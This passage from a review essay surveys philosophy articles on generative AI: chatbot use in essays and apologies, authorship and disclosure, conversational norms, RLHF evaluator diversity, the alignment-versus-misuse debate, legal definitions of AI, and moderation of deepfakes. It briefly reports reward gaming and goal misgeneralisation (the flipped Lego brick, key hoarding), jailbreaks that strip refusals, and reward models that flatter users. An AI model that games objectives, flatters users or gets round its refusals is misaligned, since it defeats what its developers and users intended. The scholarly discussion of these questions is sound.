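The reply holds for students who have a chatbot write the whole paper, but much less for a student who writes a draft and asks the chatbot for the best objection to it, which is closer to how chess players use their programs. Aylsworth and Castro would still ban chatbots entirely for some assignments, because permitted uses make forbidden ones easier to hide and people under pressure deceive themselves about the difference. Classroom evidence would be needed to establish that students behave this way.

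The duty also depends on the teacher. Aylsworth and Castro say that it applies where the assignment is well designed and someone reads the result carefully, and that oral exams or discussions might serve the same purpose. They accept that a student whose essays come back with a grade and no comments has less reason to write them, and conclude that universities and legislators must give teachers the time to do better.

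### Apologies

Alice mostly harms herself, but an apology also affects the person who receives it. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, describes a couple, Jamie and Kia, who are arguing by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads the suggested replies and sends them. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have. Kia is persuaded, and the argument ends.

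Many people will feel that Jamie has done something wrong, but it is not obvious what. Battisti does not think secrecy fully explains it, since Kia might be just as unhappy if Jamie admitted using ChatGPT. Laziness does not fully explain it either, because some people apologise well with hardly any effort. Jamie may also care a great deal about the relationship and use ChatGPT out of fear of saying the wrong thing.

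Battisti argues that some obligations in a relationship must be met by the person who owes them. If a man has promised to mow the lawn and does it badly, his partner will be happy for him to pay a gardener. But if her sister has died and he is bad at comforting people, he can't meet his obligation by paying a psychologist to comfort her, however good the psychologist is. Battisti thinks the same is true of apologies.

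Jamie therefore owes Kia an apology with what Battisti calls second-person authenticity, meaning that Kia can recognise it as Jamie's. For this, Jamie must go through the thinking and feeling that produce the apology, and the apology must fit the person Kia has come to know. A chatbot trained on all of the couple's old messages might write an apology that fits, but Jamie still wouldn't have done the thinking and feeling behind it.

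People have always asked their friends for help with such messages. Battisti sees no harm in a friend, or ChatGPT, asking questions until Jamie understands the quarrel, but thinks a friend who dictates the message creates the same problem as ChatGPT writing it. The chatbot matters more in practice because it is always available and unlikely to refuse. Battisti's position is consistent, but it means condemning something that many people do and few object to.

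Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, is more hopeful. In his version of the story, Jamie works on the prompt, rejects weak answers and edits the good ones, so Jamie and ChatGPT share the authorship. Jamie may also learn words for feelings that were hard to express. Lavazza draws on Kant's view that an act has moral worth when a person does it out of duty, and argues that Jamie deserves credit for using ChatGPT if the reason is a duty to mend the quarrel. He concludes that Jamie owes Kia a serious attempt to put things right, which can include getting help.

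Battisti replies that Kia cannot tell which parts of a co-written message are Jamie's, so she cannot judge whether Jamie has really apologised. At best she can see whether Jamie gets better at apologising over time. He also uses Kant to argue against Lavazza, saying that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. The better apology is beyond Jamie's present abilities, so on this view Jamie owes Kia only the clumsier one.

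Jamie can produce the better apology with ChatGPT. Battisti's Kantian reply rules this out only by assuming that the apology has to be Jamie's unaided work, which Lavazza disputes. Battisti's point about Kia's uncertainty is better, but Jamie could remove much of the uncertainty by showing her the whole conversation with the chatbot, so that she could see how much thought went into the message. If that would satisfy her, she was owed honesty and effort, as Lavazza's view suggests, but if she would still want the clumsy version, Battisti is right about her. He allows that couples differ in what they expect of each other, so there may be no single answer.

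Greeting cards also count against a strict reading of his first condition. A signed card can comfort someone although a stranger wrote the words, because everybody knows that cards come with the words already printed. Partners do not yet have a similar understanding about the messages they send each other. Love letters written by AI, the subject of a 2025 paper in the journal by Fröding and Peterson, raise the same question.

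The problem goes further when a model is tuned to sound like one particular person. In 2023, Porsdam Mann and colleagues trained an LLM on earlier publications by three of them, and it appeared to pick up their style and ways of arguing. Danaher and Nyholm asked in the journal in 2024 whether such "digital duplicates" make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. Voinea and her co-authors responded by looking at scarcity within relationships. Lundgren also published a commentary, and Nyholm replied to both. The worry is most convincing where people want a person's output, such as legal advice in a certain style, because a good copy can supply it. It is less convincing for Kia, who wants to hear from Jamie and would gain nothing from a second source of messages that sound like Jamie's.

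### Curators, and the question of disclosure

In 2026 the debate in the journal turned to people who write with an LLM and do part of the work themselves. Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues proposes treating such an author as a curator of texts. He adapts a scheme that the philosopher Ernest Sosa illustrated with archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. By analogy, someone who accepts a chatbot's first draft may end up with a true and well-made text, but only by luck. A good curator produces such a text through skill in choosing and combining material. Rodrigues argues that this takes four virtues, which he calls dialogical, evaluative, integrative and architectural.

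Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, praises the proposal but thinks that before people adopt Rodrigues's new concept of authorship, they should ask what they want it for and what else they might use instead. The objection matters in practice because a journal that wants someone to answer for an article could accept a curator as its author, but Alice's teacher could not. Alice might curate very well and never learn to construct an argument herself.

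Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, reject the picture of the author as a solitary genius, which makes AI look like a threat to authorship. Writers have always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour. But Uebel and Hamamra still call "AI authorship" a category mistake, because a statistical system cannot be accountable or justify itself to anyone. For them an author is a steward, a person who remains answerable for what a mixed system of people and machines produces. They agree with van Woudenberg and his co-authors that ChatGPT cannot be an author, but unlike them do not require authors to write in their own words.

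Readers can hold a steward to account more easily if they know a machine was involved. The Philosophy Paperboy, a website that tracks new philosophy articles, lists *Is Undisclosed LLM Use Morally Wrong?* under 24 April 2026. On 12 June it added *Explaining the Wrongs of Undisclosed LLM Use*, a reply to Sahebi and Montefiore.

Disclosure would address only some of the losses in the earlier cases. It would have stopped Alice's teacher from praising the wrong person, but it would not have given Alice any practice in reasoning. Readers also have to trust what is disclosed. Battisti states in both of his articles that he used ChatGPT for language support, since English is not his first language, and that the ideas, sentences and arguments are his own. Readers cannot check this, and help with language is hard to tell apart from help with sentences.

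## How should generative AI behave, and how should the law define and control it?

People who write with a chatbot have obligations to their readers, but its designers also have to decide what it should write. Designers often list possible harms, such as hate speech or false medical advice, and remove them one by one. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the journal published in 2023, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue that this approach is useful but incomplete, because a chatbot could avoid every harm on the list and still be bad at conversation.

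They start from speech acts, which they sort into five kinds. Each has its own test of success:

- **Assertives** describe the world, and are true or false.
- **Directives** advise or ask someone to do something. They are good if the listener has reason to want the result.
- **Expressives**, such as thanks and apologies, express a state of mind.
- **Performatives**, such as a declaration of war, change something just by being said, if the speaker has the authority.
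- **Commissives**, such as promises, succeed if the speaker keeps them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that chatbots should mostly avoid making declarations or promises and expressing feelings. A chatbot has no authority to declare war, and it probably cannot keep a promise to help when a user's bicycle breaks down. They allow exceptions, such as a therapy chatbot writing "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the patient knows what the system is.

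Their objection to promises applies to systems that have no lasting identity or no means of acting. Many current systems store memories, send messages and make bookings, so they could keep some promises, regardless of who counts as having made them.

### Different norms for different conversations

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperation under four maxims: give as much information as needed, say only what you have evidence for, stay relevant and be clear. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want chatbots to follow these maxims, but point out that what counts as following them depends on the purpose of the conversation. They discuss science, democratic debate and creative writing. A chatbot asked about the same factory chemical in each of these settings would need to answer differently to follow the maxims.

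A toxicologist wants a chatbot to back its assertions with evidence and keep facts apart from opinions. But no amount of evidence fully proves a hypothesis, so somebody has to decide how much is enough to call a chemical toxic. A high standard protects the manufacturer from false alarms but leaves consumers more exposed to missed dangers. The chatbot should therefore be able to explain this value judgement as well as report the data.

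At a public meeting about the factory, residents also talk about what they fear and what they want for their town. Assessing these statements takes more than checking facts, because sincerity and sound reasoning about how to reach a goal also matter. A chatbot that moderates the meeting should treat everyone as worthy of respect. It has no right to free speech, and nobody has to tolerate its opinions.

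A novelist may want a chemical to turn a river silver in a story. In fiction, a false statement is not a fault, and a character played by a chatbot can make promises.

This is why a single standard of truthfulness would not work, but the chatbot still has to recognise which kind of conversation it is in. A general-purpose chatbot receives all three requests through the same text box, and someone who wants dangerous instructions can ask for them as part of a story. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention this risk, and also mixed cases such as political satire. They leave the question of how to weigh the norms to further research and public participation.

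### Whose preferences does RLHF encode?

Developers often use RLHF to teach a model such norms, so what the model learns depends a lot on who compares its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt 2024), which appeared in the journal in 2025, looks at the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In a voluntary survey of them, 22 per cent said they were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Almost 90 per cent had a university degree, nearly three quarters were under 35, and none were 65 or older. Judging by the percentages, probably only about 19 people answered. González Barman and his co-authors rightly describe the group as young and highly educated, but they misreport their own figures when they call it almost half American and a third Filipino.

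The contractors also followed OpenAI's instructions, which classed, for example, a sentence defending Stalin's "precautions" against his enemies as potentially harmful. OpenAI first told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed this order for the final evaluations.

González Barman and colleagues argue that a narrow group harms accuracy as well as fairness, because people in different social positions notice different mistakes. Their example is primatology, where researchers long explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males and recognised the active role of females only when more women entered the field.

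They recommend four changes. Developers should:

1. choose evaluators openly, and make sure that marginalised groups take part;
2. let a panel of people with different backgrounds and values write the instructions, with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for setting moral limits;
3. stop asking each evaluator to be neutral, and instead collect, say, openly liberal and openly conservative judgements;
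4. build reward models that preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away.

The usual reward model shows why the last change matters. Suppose that 60 of 100 evaluators always prefer answer A and the other 40 always prefer answer B. The model then fits

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

The difference in scores would be the same if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and each chose A 60 per cent of the time. The scores therefore do not show whether the group is divided, and training then makes A more likely for everyone.

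González Barman and his co-authors suggest keeping several reward models, or giving more weight to evaluators with relevant expertise. Either way, somebody has to decide which model applies to which user, or who counts as an expert, so both proposals postpone the question of whose values count. Using several models could also worsen one of the faults of RLHF that González Barman and his co-authors want to correct, because a system that gives each group the answers it already likes will flatter its users.

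They also ask whether feedback from a wider public might make a model less accurate. They mention that GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023. But they have no evidence that user feedback caused the fall.

### Would easier alignment make AI safer?

These proposals assume that better alignment is good, but Yum (2024) argues in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* that it could do more harm than good.

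Yum's target is a proposal by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. It concerns language agents, which are systems that call an LLM repeatedly and store their goals and plans in ordinary language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such systems reduce three problems:

- **Badly specified rewards.** Researchers once rewarded a system for raising the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one. It turned the red brick upside down. A language agent can take the instruction in plain words.
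- **Goals that generalise badly.** Another system learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went on hoarding them. A language agent could use common sense about what keys are for.
- **Opaque reasoning.** People can read a language agent's plans.

Yum accepts all this for the sake of argument, and reasons as follows:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions.
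2. They therefore also make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions.
3. They therefore make harmful systems more likely, and this probably makes the strategy more harmful than beneficial overall.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini grants the first two premises. He also grants most of the first half of the third premise, since he accepts that there may be a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment. He and Yum disagree about the second half, the claim that the harm probably outweighs the benefit.

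Let *M* be the expected harm from malicious use and *A* the expected harm from misaligned systems, with the subscript 1 if developers adopt the strategy and 0 if they do not. If these are the only two effects, the strategy makes the world less safe only if

$$M_1-M_0 > A_0-A_1$$

Yum's argument supports the claim that the left side is positive, but the left side must also be larger than the right. Yum compares good outcomes of well-aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, with bad ones, such as surveillance and new bioweapons. Kirk-Giannini objects that many of these outcomes would happen with or without language agents, so they hardly affect either side. He also notes that Yum's list omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, although the strategy's main purpose is to prevent one.

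Yum says that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, and gives the example of a program that was supposed to write Christmas carols but produced nonsense. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of advanced systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, and that the carol program's failure is no evidence about those systems.

Yum's best argument is that some harms are irreversible, since an engineered disease could kill everyone. But a misaligned system could do that too, so irreversibility does not favour either side. Kirk-Giannini is right that Yum has not established the overall conclusion, but he does not establish the opposite either, because neither estimates any of the four quantities. Yum's practical advice is milder than the third premise. He thinks it would be rash to give up language agents entirely, and wants separate measures against misuse and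 misalignment.

The dispute also depends on what alignment means. A system aligned with its operator's intentions will help a terrorist who operates it, while one aligned with widely shared human values would refuse. Yum's second premise follows easily only if alignment means following the operator's intentions. In reply to a similar objection, he says that attackers can remove or get around such refusals, as people who "jailbreak" chatbots already do. This is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but it makes misuse as much a security problem as an alignment problem.

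### Floridi's consensus on a legal definition

Before the law can hold anyone responsible for either kind of harm, it has to establish which systems it covers. In *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), Floridi argued that Europe and the United States were coming to agree on a legal definition of AI. He compared the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The dispute over defining *generative* AI is separate, since a legal definition only has to settle what a law applies to.

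Both texts defined AI as something that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Floridi thought this phrase mattered because it makes clear that every goal pursued with AI comes from people. In his view, if a system discriminates or makes a mistake, one should look for the people behind it. He considered talk of what AI "wants" silly at best, and at worst a way for companies to avoid responsibility. This fits his thesis of agency without intelligence, in which a system can act but has no mind to form purposes.

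The second point was that the Commission put "content" first among the outputs of AI, while the order listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions. Floridi found the omission astonishing, because debates about education, copyright, deepfakes and propaganda are all about machines that produce content. He wrote that the order, read strictly, did not cover much of generative AI.

He was right about the sentence he quoted but not about the order as a whole. The same section separately defined generative AI as models that generate synthetic content, including text, images, audio and video, and a later section covered how to label such content.

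Floridi suggested that "content" was missing because the order took its definition from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a law more concerned with defence and security. A simpler explanation, found in his own tables, is that the Act follows, almost word for word, an earlier definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that did not mention content either.

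In 2023 the OECD revised its definition, adding "content", which Floridi welcomed, and replacing "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", which he called a mistake. The European Union then followed the OECD on both points in *Article 3* of the Act (European Commission's copy). *Recital 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that the definition should stay close to the work of international organisations.

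| Text | What AI is | Objectives | Outputs named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | software | human-defined | content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US executive order, 2023 | machine-based system | human-defined | predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| AI Act as adopted, 2024 | machine-based system | explicit or implicit | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

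So Europe and the United States no longer agree on the phrase Floridi considered the core of the consensus, and they still differ on content. But they moved closer on another point he raised. He had worried that a definition limited to software might lead manufacturers to keep AI out of fridges and cars, whereas the adopted Act refers to machine-based systems, as the American text does.

The phrase "implicit objectives" clearly applies to the system that hoarded keys, although Floridi doubted that the phrase meant anything. The system's designers wanted it to open chests, but it learned to collect keys, an objective that nobody had written down. Companies still can't blame the machine under the new wording, because the Act imposes duties on "providers", whom it defines as people, companies or public bodies. The exact meaning of the Act's definition of an AI system is still open. The European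 Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

### The law at the end of 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The definition remained in force because it is in an Act of Congress, and Trump's order on AI three days later used the same provision. The definition still refers to human-defined objectives and does not mention content.

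The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The definition of an AI system is unchanged in artificialintelligenceact.eu's current text of *Article 3*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

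Other rules already apply. The Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and there is a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to the law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment also added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says they deal with generating non-consensual intimate material, or sexual deepfakes.

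By December 2023, Floridi had found a similarity between two texts, but it came largely from wording that both sides had borrowed. It was not a stable agreement about responsibility, and it disappeared when only one side updated its wording.

### What should platforms do with synthetic content?

Laws on AI systems mostly regulate the companies that build or use them, but once somebody posts a deepfake, a social media platform has to decide whether to leave it up. In *Moderating Synthetic Content*, Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) compare four policies for making that decision.

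Fisher and her co-authors oppose banning all AI-generated content from platforms because detection is unreliable and a ban would also remove satire, art and useful summaries.

One option is to require labels on AI-generated content. Fisher and her co-authors support labelling because people have an interest in knowing where content comes from, and in a separate article, *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024), Fisher calls it an essential first step. But people who want to deceive others will not label their posts, and a sexual deepfake still humiliates its victim when everyone knows it is fake.

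A third option is to write special rules for synthetic content, as several platforms have done. Meta's original rule covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. It missed fake audio, such as a recording, released before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a politician seemed to discuss electoral fraud. It also missed videos that showed people doing things they had not done. Meta has since changed the rule.

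Fisher and colleagues recommend the fourth option, which is to apply the same rules to all content, however it was made. Their example is a post claiming that geologists advise eating at least one small rock a day. If readers don't know where the post came from, it is equally dangerous whether a person wrote it as a joke or a chatbot produced it. They recommend that platforms improve and enforce their existing rules against dangerous falsehoods, harassment and hate speech.

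This argument is convincing for a single post but less clearly so for millions, and Fisher and her co-authors accept that generative AI makes the problem much larger. Moderators may be unable to enforce a rule that worked when a convincing fake took days to make, now that making one takes seconds. Special rules for synthetic posts would not solve this, because platforms would first have to detect them. Limits on how much one account can post would help more, and they can apply to everyone.

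The recommendation is also compatible with Europe's new prohibitions, even though these single out AI. Fisher and her co-authors think that developers have their own duties to restrict what their tools can produce. A law can therefore forbid a tool made for sexual deepfakes while a platform removes all non-consensual sexual images, including those made by hand.

They do treat bots differently from people. Removing a person's post restricts that person's freedom of speech, so the platform has to show that the person had a duty not to post it. A bot has no such freedom, so only the interests of its audience count in favour of keeping its post. This makes it easier to justify removing harmful posts by bots, and a platform may even ban bots so that its users mostly meet other people.
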